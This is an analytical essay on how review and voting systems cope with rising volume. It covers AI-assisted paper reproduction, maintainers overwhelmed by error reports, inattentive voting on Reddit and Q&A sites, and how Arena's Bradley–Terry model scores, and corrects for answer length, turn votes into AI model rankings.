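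SAI, a company co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, chose a more selective group, the 168 papers that ICML picked for talks. Its system downloaded the code and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with each paper. 机器之心 reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions, and that more than 80 per cent of the claims held up in only eight of them. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) also gives eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Many failures came from missing files, broken software or models that had gone offline, which leave open whether the claims are true. Others were more serious. One paper reported that its method trained only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31 per cent.

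A full reproduction cost a median of about $8,900, and volunteer reviewers have almost no time for such work. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are more overloaded than before. Low rates are also not unique to machine learning. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that independent teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal and could fully reproduce only 28.4 per cent from the raw data.

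Evidence on how far to trust an agent's findings is better when people check them. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. After a second pass to remove doubtful findings, the agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Most were incomplete code or differences between what a paper described and what its code did. Eleven researchers then examined 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 per cent incorrect and a further 8.3 per cent trivial. The test did not measure how many problems the agent missed.

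### When reviewers stop accepting reports

Donald Knuth, author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report errors in his books for more than fifty years. He credits the first finder of each error with $2.56 at a fictional bank (Newsroom America, *THE CAT ANOMALY #7*, 2026). In November 2026 he stopped looking at new reports because, as he explains in *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), language models have made his readers so productive that reports arrive faster than he can read them. He insists on verifying every report himself, and "the amount of available time is now less than zero". He will ignore anything submitted after 25 November until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the relevant book.

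Knuth said he was pausing the practice temporarily. He had sampled the recent reports at random and found that the vast majority repeated issues that other readers had already submitted. Such a report can be correct and still require him to read it carefully. He did not complain of invented errors, although Matias (2026), a researcher, wrote on social media that Knuth had ended the practice because of "LLM slop". An up-to-date list would let readers discard most repeats before sending them, but it would not stop reports of errors that a model had made up.

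In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended the project's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. He had complained of a flood of poor reports, many of them AI-generated, about flaws that did not exist. Ending the payments makes sense as a way to deter people who send in guesses for money, but it also removes a reward for careful work.

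Valid reports can exhaust a maintainer even faster than invalid ones, because the flaws they describe have to be repaired. Suppose 100 reports arrive in a month, each takes half an hour to judge, and each real flaw takes three hours to repair. If only five reports are right, the month's work is 50 hours of judging and 15 of repairs, or 65 hours in total. If 80 are right, the repairs take 240 hours and the total is 290. That is more than four times the work, although it improves the program. More accurate models likewise give people more findings to act on. Naito separates the work of judging an item from the work of responding to it, and argues that greater accuracy does not reduce the second.

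Mathematicians face a similar load. According to *Managing Verification Debt*, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 families of problems while mathematicians were still working through a long proof from a month earlier. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some were later revised or withdrawn. Even when a computer has checked a proof, someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

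### How much saved time goes into checking

Outside formal review, people check AI output as part of their own work. Achim cites a 2026 survey by Codreanu and colleagues in which 46 per cent of scientists who said that AI saved them time reported spending more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For someone who saves eight hours a week, that would be more than two hours.

Checking therefore noticeably reduces the benefit, but for most of these scientists it need not eliminate it. The figure is self-reported, and a person who checks for two hours may still miss important errors.

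### What can be attributed to AI

Reviewers were scarce long before ChatGPT. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 per cent in 2003 to 37 per cent in 2015. The number of scientific publications grew by an estimated 4 to 6 per cent a year over much of the twentieth century, and Naito notes that it was growing faster than the number of active researchers before generative AI became widespread.

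Reviewers also missed serious problems. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should publish refutations, lists prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested. One of them, on using condensed data to protect privacy, won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022. In a study described by 程, an error-finding system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged an average of 3.8 errors per NeurIPS paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. The average was therefore already nearly two-thirds of its 2025 level before ChatGPT was released. The increase could come from hastier authors, weaker reviewing, or longer and more mathematical papers.

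Some changes do come from AI. Pangram found many fully machine-written reviews for ICLR 2026 but none in its 2022 control, and language models are the obvious source of the invented references. Knuth attributes the rise in reports to language models. Achim cites research by Kusumegi and colleagues in which more sophisticated writing was associated with greater publication success for human-written manuscripts but with lower success for AI-assisted ones. This supports the claim that AI has made polish a poorer sign of quality, although publication is an imperfect measure of quality.

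The doubling of submissions at ICML is harder to explain. Kusumegi and colleagues also estimate that authors who adopted language models afterwards produced 24 to 89 per cent more manuscripts, depending on their field and background. But in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that papers being easier to produce does not by itself establish that AI caused submissions to rise. The field has also attracted many more people. Attendance at ICML, in person and online, rose from somewhat over 8,000 in 2025 to 22,789 in 2026, though some came because the conference had accepted twice as many papers.

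Checking papers for AI-generated text only partly shows whether AI is behind the growth in submissions. Emi found that 9 per cent of ICLR 2026 submissions were more than half AI-generated, which is far too few to account for a doubling. The share was much higher among papers that argue for a position, with NeurIPS finding AI-generated text throughout 273 of 969 such submissions in 2026. An author who uses AI to write code and run experiments, but writes the paper by hand, can also produce more papers, and a text detector would miss this use of AI.

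## Finding out whether voters read and what their votes are worth

People who vote on answers on a website, unlike conference reviewers, haven't agreed to read what they judge. The vote count looks the same whether they studied an answer or glanced at it, so the only way to tell is to observe them before they vote.

### What Reddit users did before voting

Reddit is a website where people post links, pictures and short texts for others to vote on. Its front page shows voting arrows beside each headline, so users can vote on a post without opening it. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) measured how often users do this. Its 309 participants, all registered Reddit users, installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes on the site from August 2015 to July 2016. The researchers counted a user as having looked at a post if they opened its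 content or comments before voting.

The participants voted on 41,540 posts, and in 30,421 cases (73 per cent) they had opened neither the content nor the comments. A few very active people could dominate that total, so Glenski and colleagues also calculated a figure for each voter. Thirty-one per cent of voters opened the content or comments before less than a fifth of their votes, while 17 per cent did so before at least four-fifths. The rest were spread fairly evenly in between. People who voted often were about as likely to look first as people who voted rarely, so a site could not solve the problem by ignoring its most frequent voters.

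The 73 per cent figure only approximates the share of inattentive votes. The extension recorded only what happened on Reddit, so a participant who had already read an article on a newspaper's site counted as not having looked. Some posts, such as one-line jokes, can also be judged from the headline alone. But a participant who opened a long article for two seconds did count as having looked, so the share of votes that followed a careful read could be well below the remaining 27 per cent. The participants were also volunteers who knew that the extension was recording them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

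Participants were also about four times as likely to click or vote on the top post as on the tenth, and their activity dropped sharply after the 25th, where the page ended. *Predicting User-Interactions on Reddit* (Glenski and Weninger, 2017), a later analysis of 186 of the same people, found only a small effect of position on the front page and a clearer one within Reddit's topic communities. Posts lower down therefore get fewer votes partly because fewer people notice them.

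Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger also looked for signs of fatigue. For each upvote, they measured how much the post's score rose afterwards, compared with the typical score in that community. Among people whose sessions mostly lasted more than 53 minutes, posts upvoted late in a session gained less afterwards than posts upvoted early. People with shorter sessions showed no significant decline. Tiredness could explain this, but participants also moved down to lower-ranked posts as a session went on. The measure also depends on how well people spot what will become popular, which may have little to do with what is correct. There was no evidence that tired voters were less likely to open a post before voting on it.

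### Whether the figure applies to answers

A question-and-answer page shows the whole answer next to the voting arrows. Voters don't have to click to see it, so a log of clicks cannot show whether they read it. By the Reddit definition, almost everyone who votes on a Stack Overflow answer counts as having looked, because they had to open the page to reach the arrows. The 73 per cent figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many of them read the answer.

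The Reddit data has the same gap. The researchers could check whether participants had read a post before voting on it, but they couldn't do this for comments, which received more than four times as many votes. Comments, like answers, usually appear in full, so votes on them are the most similar to votes on answers.

People also vote for different reasons on the two kinds of site. An upvote on Reddit may mean only that a headline was funny, whereas an upvote on an answer should mean that the answer is useful, and people may take more care over it. But checking whether code works takes much more effort than opening a link. The Reddit study is good evidence that many people will vote without looking if the page lets them, but we can't use it to work out what share of votes on answers are inattentive.

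A site could estimate that share by recording when each answer came into view, how long it stayed there, whether the voter scrolled to the end, and when they voted. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word answer takes about 75 seconds to read. Someone who votes after 5 seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, unless they read it on an earlier visit. A long stay is weaker evidence, because the person may have left the page open while doing something else. Time on the page therefore gives an upper limit on the share of voters who read carefully. Copying the code, leaving, and coming back later to vote would be better evidence, because it suggests that the voter tried the code.

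*Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) used logs from Gunosy, a Japanese news app, and found that 28 per cent of visits to an article lasted 5 seconds or less. If Reddit users behaved similarly, a fair number of those who opened a post before voting did not read it either. *Understanding Documentation Use Through Log Analysis* (2023) measured how long developers spent on the documentation pages of four Google services. These pages are closer to programming answers than news articles are, but neither study connects reading time to votes.

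There is more evidence on which features of an answer attract votes. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues analysed 250 Stack Exchange communities in *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016). Users seemed to rely on simple cues, such as an answer's place in the list and how much of the screen it filled, rather than evaluate all the answers. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. These cues predicted behaviour better when a question had more answers, as one would expect if people had no time to read them all.

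Following such cues can be sensible, since acceptance suggests that an answer worked for somebody, and a long answer may be thorough. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) separated position from quality by showing paid online workers answers in an arbitrary order on an imitation of Stack Exchange. Even a slightly better position made workers up to 30 per cent more likely to choose an answer, though paid workers may care less about the result than programmers who need the code.

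### What one vote is worth

The value of a vote depends on how differently people vote on correct and wrong answers. Suppose that voters who read carefully upvote 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and downvote the rest. Voters who don't read upvote 70 per cent of answers, whether correct or wrong. If p is the share of voters who read, one upvote multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by

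(0.9p + 0.7(1 − p)) / (0.2p + 0.7(1 − p)).

The top line is the chance that a voter upvotes a correct answer, and the bottom line is the chance that a voter upvotes a wrong one. The last column below assumes even starting odds and no downvotes. Odds of 10 to 1 mean the answer is about 91 per cent likely to be correct.

| Share of voters who read | Chance of an upvote if correct | Chance of an upvote if wrong | One upvote multiplies the odds by | Upvotes needed for odds of 10 to 1 |
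|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 86% | 30% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 40% | 78% | 50% | 1.6 | 6 |
| 27% | 75% | 57% | 1.3 | 8 |
| 10% | 72% | 65% | 1.1 | 23 |
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 1 | no number is enough |

The 27 per cent is the share of posts that the Reddit participants opened before voting, and serves here only as an example of low attention. The 90 and 20 per cent are also assumptions. If readers often missed errors, every vote would be worth less. The same reasoning applies when people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer.

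If fewer than 40 per cent of voters read, even wrong answers get more upvotes than downvotes on average. With 27 per cent reading, a wrong answer that receives 100 votes scores about +13, and a correct one about +51. Sorting by score still puts the correct answer first, but a positive score no longer suggests that an answer is right. A visitor who finds only one answer, with a score of +13, has no other score to compare it with.

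Downvotes are stronger evidence than upvotes in this example because non-readers cast fewer of them. With 27 per cent reading, one downvote multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 1.8. An answer with eight upvotes and six downvotes has a score of +2, but the odds that it is wrong are about three to one. If the six people who disliked it had left without voting, the page would show eight upvotes and no sign of disagreement. This may happen often, since the 186 Reddit users in the later analysis cast 27,618 upvotes and only 2,431 downvotes. It therefore helps to know how many people saw an answer, as well as how many voted, when interpreting its score.

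The number of votes needed also depends on how often answers are right before anyone votes. If nine out of ten are correct, the odds are already 9 to 1, and one upvote is enough to pass 10 to 1 even if only 27 per cent of voters read. On a site where 98 per cent of answers are correct, votes are useful mainly for warning visitors about the other 2 per cent. Three downvotes and no upvotes would make an answer there more likely wrong than right if 80 per cent of voters read, but it would take seven downvotes if only 27 per cent did.

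### When more votes stop helping

If non-readers react independently, as in the table, the noise from their votes averages out. With enough votes, a correct answer settles at about 75 per cent upvotes and a wrong one at about 57 per cent, so low attention only means a site needs more votes.

In practice, non-readers tend to like the same things. Suppose that 40 per cent of them upvote the plainest answers and all of them upvote the most polished, with other answers spread evenly in between. The average is still 70 per cent. If polish is unrelated to correctness and 27 per cent of voters read, correct answers end up with 54 to 97 per cent upvotes, and wrong ones with 35 to 78 per cent. An answer at 70 per cent could be a fairly plain correct one or a polished wrong one, and no number of extra votes would show which. In this example, 57 per cent of answers fall in the range where the two groups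 overlap, and votes there don't change the odds that an answer is correct. The overlap disappears only if at least 46 per cent of voters read.

Voters who don't read the answers distort the ranking because some answers look more polished than others. If every answer looked equally good, these voters would treat them all alike, and the votes of people who do read would decide the order. In this respect, a site that mixes rough human answers with smooth AI answers is worse off than one where everybody writes with the same tool.

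Non-readers may also follow existing votes. As an extreme case, suppose they upvote every answer with a positive score, downvote every answer with a negative score, and upvote 70 per cent of answers at zero. If 27 per cent of voters read the answers, 81 per cent of correct answers and half of wrong ones end up with a score that keeps rising, so a high score multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.6. For a visitor who doesn't know how many people voted, a score of 500 is little better as evidence than a score of 50, because the first few votes largely decided whether the score would rise or fall.

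Real voters follow one another less strictly than this, and two large experiments measured how much. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik and colleagues (2013) randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on an unnamed site that, according to MIT News, operates much like Reddit. A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final rating by 25 per cent on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, differences in their quality cannot explain this effect. Other users tended to correct fake negative ratings.

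The false votes might have changed people's opinions or attracted a different kind of voter. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary by one of the experimenters, reports little evidence that they attracted different voters. The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes after a positive rating, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. The site also listed comments by date, not score, so a false upvote did not move a comment to a more prominent position.

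A single vote on a new Reddit post affects its later score. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave 93,019 new posts a random upvote, a random downvote or no vote, and checked the scores four days later. Not counting the experimenters' own vote, an upvote raised the final score by 11 per cent on average and a downvote lowered it by 5 per cent. Posts given an upvote were also about 25 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000. They attribute most of the gain to visibility. An upvote moves a post up the list, where more people see it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes.

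A parallel experiment on 96,486 comments had different results. A random upvote had no significant effect on the average score, but a random downvote reduced it by 37 per cent. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long discussion a single downvote may be enough to hide a comment. Muchnik and colleagues, by contrast, had found that upvotes had lasting effects and downvotes did not. The effect of an early vote thus depends heavily on how the site arranges its pages.

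With an average gain of 11 or 25 per cent, an answer that would have received 8 votes gets one or two more, which is too few to make a bad answer look excellent. Early votes matter most when competing answers have similar scores or few votes. This is common, since at least half of the Reddit posts ended with a score of 2 or less. Neither experiment used answers that were right or wrong, and a programmer who has just run the code has a good reason to ignore the score. But if some voters copy earlier votes, eight upvotes are weaker evidence than eight independent judgements, and the table overstates their value.

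A site can reduce this effect by changing what voters see. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which people rated posts shown in different orders. A random order gave the least biased ratings, while ranking by popularity gave inconsistent results because small early differences grew. But a random order shows people a lot of uninteresting material, and most visitors to a question-and-answer site want to find the best answer quickly.

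### How people have voted on AI answers

Shin and Son (2026), in *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?*, combined three detectors of AI-generated text and ran them on 1.46 million answers from Naver Knowledge iN, South Korea's most popular question-and-answer site. The combined detector classed 75,558 of the answers, or about 5 per cent, as AI-generated. The share peaked at 27 per cent in the third quarter of 2023.

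| Average per answer | Detected AI answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Downvotes | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Share selected by the asker | 42.8% | 43.9% |
| Length in words | 131 | 77 |

Shin and Son conclude that users did not clearly react differently to AI and human answers. That fits the upvotes and selections, but the AI answers received 40 per cent fewer downvotes, and the confidence intervals for the two averages are far apart. Human answers were also more likely to get more than five votes of either kind.

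Detection errors are too small to explain why the groups look so similar. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged just under 1 per cent of human answers. Human answers far outnumbered AI answers, so at that rate about 18 per cent of the flagged answers would be human. This would hide roughly a fifth of any real difference between the groups. The age of the answers is a larger source of uncertainty, because nearly all the AI answers date from 2023 or later and many of the human answers had longer to collect votes.

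AI and human answers may have received equal votes because they were equally good. Language models can answer many everyday questions well, and the people who posted AI answers were somewhat more likely to hold Naver's expert badge (14 per cent compared with 10). Some of them may also have checked the text before posting it.

But equal votes can also hide a large difference in correctness if few voters read. Suppose that 80 per cent of human answers and 60 per cent of AI answers are correct, that 27 per cent of voters read, and that readers upvote all the correct answers and no others. If non-readers upvote 70 per cent of the human answers and 75 per cent of the better-looking AI answers, the votes are nearly equal: on average, human answers get upvotes from about 73 per cent of voters and AI answers from about 71 per cent. If 80 per cent of voters read, human answers would stay ahead, by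 78 per cent to 68 per cent, even if non-readers upvoted every AI answer. Equal votes are good evidence of equal correctness only where most voters read, and nobody knows the share of readers on Naver.

In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025), 846 paid participants chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. They generally preferred the AI answers, though less strongly when they could see which answers were AI-generated. The AI answers were longer on average, and the experiment measured only which answer people preferred.

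The participants probably skimmed. They made an average of 3.8 choices each, which involved about 2,400 words of answers, and spent an average of 6.6 minutes on the whole survey. Reading all of that would have required 360 words a minute, about one and a half times the normal reading speed, even with no time spent on the survey's questions about age and education. So the result is a poor guide to what people would choose after reading carefully, though it may fairly reflect what quick readers like.

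On Stack Overflow, askers became less likely to accept answers from one group of users after the release of ChatGPT. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, compared the year before the release with the year after. They took users who had posted at least ten times in the first year and separated those who had mostly asked questions from those who had mostly answered them. To see whose answers had become more like an AI's, they had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 of the site's questions and measured how close users' answers were in meaning to GPT-3.5's.

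Answers by the former askers became more similar to the AI versions as soon as ChatGPT came out, while those by the established answerers hardly changed. The acceptance rate for the former askers' answers dropped by about 2 percentage points and kept falling, while the rate for the established answerers rose by about 2 points. Kim and colleagues found that neither harder questions nor more competition from other answers seemed to explain the former askers' decline. They suggest that these users' answers contained more errors, or that askers had come to prefer established answerers.

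The accepted share may also have fallen because the mix of people answering changed. The number of former askers who posted answers fell from 7,308 in the first year to 3,413 in the second. The average number of answers per person rose, but largely because people who had written few answers stopped. Those who answered in both years wrote about as many as before, so the group as a whole probably wrote fewer answers. If the people who stopped had been unusually successful, the accepted share would have fallen even if nobody's answers had become worse. Stack Overflow also banned AI answers only days after ChatGPT's release, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate.

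If errors do explain the decline, askers on Stack Overflow noticed something that the votes on Naver did not show. That is plausible, because a programmer can often run a proposed fix, while many of Naver's questions have no quick test. The AI answers on Stack Overflow also came from the much weaker models of 2022 and 2023. But acceptance is one person's choice, and Kim and colleagues could not compare it with the community's votes, because the public data contain only each answer's total upvotes on the day someone copied the database and do not show when people voted.

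An earlier attempt to compare votes on Stack Overflow is of little help. For *Investigating the Relative Impact of Generative AI vs. Humans*, Shan, Pienta and Thatcher collected 60,668 answers from the five days between ChatGPT's release and the ban. Answers that their detector classed as AI-generated scored 0.02 points lower, compared with an average score of 0.23. But the detector was made for GPT-2, a much older model, and it flagged more than a quarter of the answers. The answers analyzed averaged just 27 words, which is very little text for a detector to judge.

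None of these studies checked whether the answers were correct. To find out whether the equal votes on Naver were deserved, experts would have to grade a random sample of AI and human answers without seeing the votes or the authors' names.

Some communities may have few AI answers to vote on. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026) compared Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as on law or computer problems, with hobby communities such as knitting. Ibrahim and Zaki ran two AI-text detectors on 223,775 comments from before ChatGPT's release and from 2024 and 2025. If people were pasting chatbot answers into advice discussions, machine-written comments should have increased more there than in the hobby communities. Neither detector found a larger increase in the advice communities. The more reliable one estimated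 the difference at about half a percentage point in the other direction, with a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

The comparison cannot rule out an equal increase in both kinds of community, because the method cancels it out. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested the detectors on replies written by four AI models. Neither detector could reliably recognize replies from DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2, so answers written with models like these could have become common without appearing in the results.

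## Reading the votes that rank and train AI models

Votes also rank whole AI models. The best-known site is Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two anonymous models, side by side (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterwards. Voters therefore can't copy earlier votes or favour a brand, but they can vote without reading either answer.

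AI companies cite the resulting leaderboard and use it to choose between versions of their models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the laboratories whose models it ranks.

### How votes become scores

Each visitor compares only two models, and different visitors see different pairs. To combine their votes, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every AI model a score R and predicts that model A beats model B with probability

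1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena chooses the scores that best fit all the recorded votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64 per cent of their battles, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change any prediction.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that giving each model a single score produces inaccurate odds between closely related models, such as two versions of the same model, although correcting for this hardly changes the order of the leaderboard. Direct comparisons are better for choosing between two such models, and about 260 votes are enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

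### Random votes and biased votes

Careless voting can affect these scores in two different ways. Suppose that 60 per cent of voters read both answers and prefer the better model 70 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent don't read them. Those who don't read might click at random, or they might all choose the longer answer, which in this example always comes from the weaker model.

| Voters | Better model's win rate | Better model's score |
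|---|---|---|
| All read | 70% | 147 points ahead |
| 40% click at random | 62% | 85 points ahead |
| 40% choose the longer answer | 42% | 56 points behind |

Random votes split evenly, so if they make up 40 per cent of the total, the better model's win rate falls from 70 per cent to 62 per cent (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50). The better model stays ahead, but the site needs about three times as many votes to be equally sure of the order. If the weaker model always writes the longer answer, votes based on length reverse the order once they exceed 29 per cent of the total.

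Random votes can still change a ranking when models are close together and votes are few. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 real Arena votes on 64 models, replaced 10 per cent with random ones and recalculated the ranking. Of the three models they followed, one rose from 39th place to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and one stayed 21st. These moves look like chance, since they went in opposite directions and random votes favour no model. Fewer than a tenth of the votes involved any of the three models, an average of under 2,000 each. With so few votes, a score has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way, even if every voter reads the answers. Arena had collected about 2 million votes by October 2024, so the same share of random votes should move most models less on the real leaderboard.

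The 10 per cent is an assumption, and Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the real share. Looking for voters who disagree with the others doesn't help much, because careful people disagree too. When four computer science students rated answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time, their agreement was often barely better than chance.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes and found that removing 0.003 per cent of all votes, or one or two in 50,000, changed which model ranked first. This mostly means that the top two models were nearly tied, so a user would lose little by choosing either. Because the removed votes were selected for their influence, losing one or two random votes would rarely have the same effect. Rankings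 from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, were harder to change.

Several research teams have also shown that people could raise a model's rank by voting dishonestly, so a score can be misleading even if ordinary voters are careful.

### How carefully Arena's voters judge

In an article attacking the Arena leaderboard, Surge AI claims that voters skim for two seconds and click on their favourite, but it gives no measured reading times. Surge AI sells human evaluation to AI companies, so it benefits if they distrust free votes. The firm reports that it examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one of the article's examples, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one.

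If there had been a winner in all 500 votes, even picking it by coin flip would have produced only about 50 per cent disagreement. The result therefore depends heavily on how the firm chose the votes and treated ties and matters of taste, and it does not show that half of all Arena votes are wrong.

Two seconds would be too short to read two answers. The answers in Arena's early data averaged 269 tokens (pieces of words), or about 200 words, so reading two of them takes about 100 seconds at normal speed.

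The best evidence on timing comes from a smaller site, described in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where visitors compared assistants that AI agents had trained. A vote counted only if the visitor had had time to read both answers and the vote passed other checks. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77 per cent) passed every check, and in the second, 1,319 of 1,444 (91 per cent) did. Most voters on this site therefore took much longer than two seconds. However, many of them were probably researchers, because the first round took place partly at a scientific conference. Voters also may not have read both answers even when they had time to. They nearly always noticed when one of the answers was off-topic, but they could have done so at a glance.

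Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena's votes by giving 160 randomly selected battles to graduate students, whom they call experts. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, and spent 3 to 5 minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. Arena's voters agreed with the students 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

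That conclusion is too generous, because GPT-4-Turbo took part in every battle and usually won. Two people who both choose it most of the time will often agree even if neither has read the answers. The table compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each judge had chosen GPT-4-Turbo just as often, but without regard to the answers. The calculation ignores ties, and including them would lower the expected figures.

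| Judges | Against Llama-2-13b: observed | Expected | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo: observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Voters and second expert | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| The two experts | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

The observed figures come from at most 160 battles, so their margins of error are at least 5 to 7 points, and some of these differences could be due to chance. The test can't show how well voters judge two models of similar quality, the comparison that matters at the top of a leaderboard.

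The same data give a rough idea of how much noise the votes contain. Voters chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13b 81 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 88 per cent for the experts. The figures against GPT-3.5-Turbo were 76 and 86 per cent. If random clicking alone explained these gaps, it would make up about 18 per cent of the votes in the first comparison and 27 per cent in the second. Voters who read the answers but missed errors would have a similar effect.

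### Whether voters became less careful

Arena grew quickly in 2024, so we can test whether votes become less informative as their number rises. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. If voters had become less attentive, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner should have drifted towards half. That share showed no trend from January to August 2024, when people cast 92 per cent of these votes. It had fallen during 2023, but the early data contain few votes and few models.

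This is evidence against step 5 of the argument, that the quality signal weakens as volume grows, at least for this site in those months. It doesn't show how attentive voters were to begin with, because the line would also be flat if a steady 40 per cent of votes were random.

The voters' standard did change. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17 per cent over the whole period, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both years. New voters arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers, and returning voters also became harsher. The rise was almost as large after Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, content and difficulty of the questions.

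A rating such as "good" or "bad" therefore meant something different in 2024 than in 2023, whereas choices between two answers remained comparable. A company that tracks complaints could conclude that an unchanged product has become worse. Chen and colleagues were able to remove most of this drift in ratings by measuring it on other unchanged models and subtracting it. A company could do the same by keeping a few old models in its tests.

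### Correcting for length and layout

In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that picked a winner, even though only votes with enough reading time counted. Arena has tried to correct for this preference. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control", which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. It measures a difference in length as

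(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

A 520-token answer thus counts as about the same length as a 500-token one, while a 40-token answer counts as far longer than a 20-token one. The calculation estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, then removes the part of each model's score that these features explain.

Length mattered most in the weights that Arena published in 2024. A typical difference in length (one standard deviation) was worth about 43 points, while lists, headings and bold text were worth 3 to 5 points each. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably. Arena has shown the corrected ranking by default since May 2025.

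Li and colleagues warn that the correction may remove too much. A longer answer sometimes wins because it explains more, and votes alone cannot show whether a reader valued the explanation or liked the look of a full page. If better models tend to write longer answers for good reason, style control penalizes them for it.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, analyzes 137,293 votes from compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Correcting for layout, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But the corrected rankings did not clearly match independent tests of ability any better than the original ones, so Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

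Bold text increased an answer's odds of winning. A varied vocabulary also increased them, by about 17 per cent for a typical difference. Voters can see bold text at a glance, but they have to read at least some of an answer to notice its vocabulary. The effect of vocabulary therefore suggests that many voters read something, although varied wording may accompany other qualities that they noticed.

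Style control also misses anything it doesn't measure. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used a lottery built into compar:IA to compare stored answers, which appeared all at once, with freshly written ones. The stored answers won only 22 per cent of the votes that picked a winner. If they were otherwise as good, the way they appeared reduced their share of the votes as much as a 220-point rating deficit would. No correction based on the text of the answers could detect this effect.

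### Checking the facts separately

Arena does not appear to have answered Surge AI directly, and its most detailed reply to critics does not address whether voters read the answers. That reply concerns *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which accused Arena of letting large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Arena promised clearer rules and agreed to mark some new scores as provisional, but it disputed the size of the advantage. It put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said that even this would disappear as new votes came in.

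In July 2026, however, Arena conceded part of Surge AI's complaint. Its article *Factuality in the Arena* says that checking facts by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether an answer is correct. Arena used AI systems with web search to check more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. On the main text leaderboard, answers contained five claims on average, and 87 per cent of the claims were true. If errors were spread at random, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one error, though in practice errors are probably concentrated in some answers.

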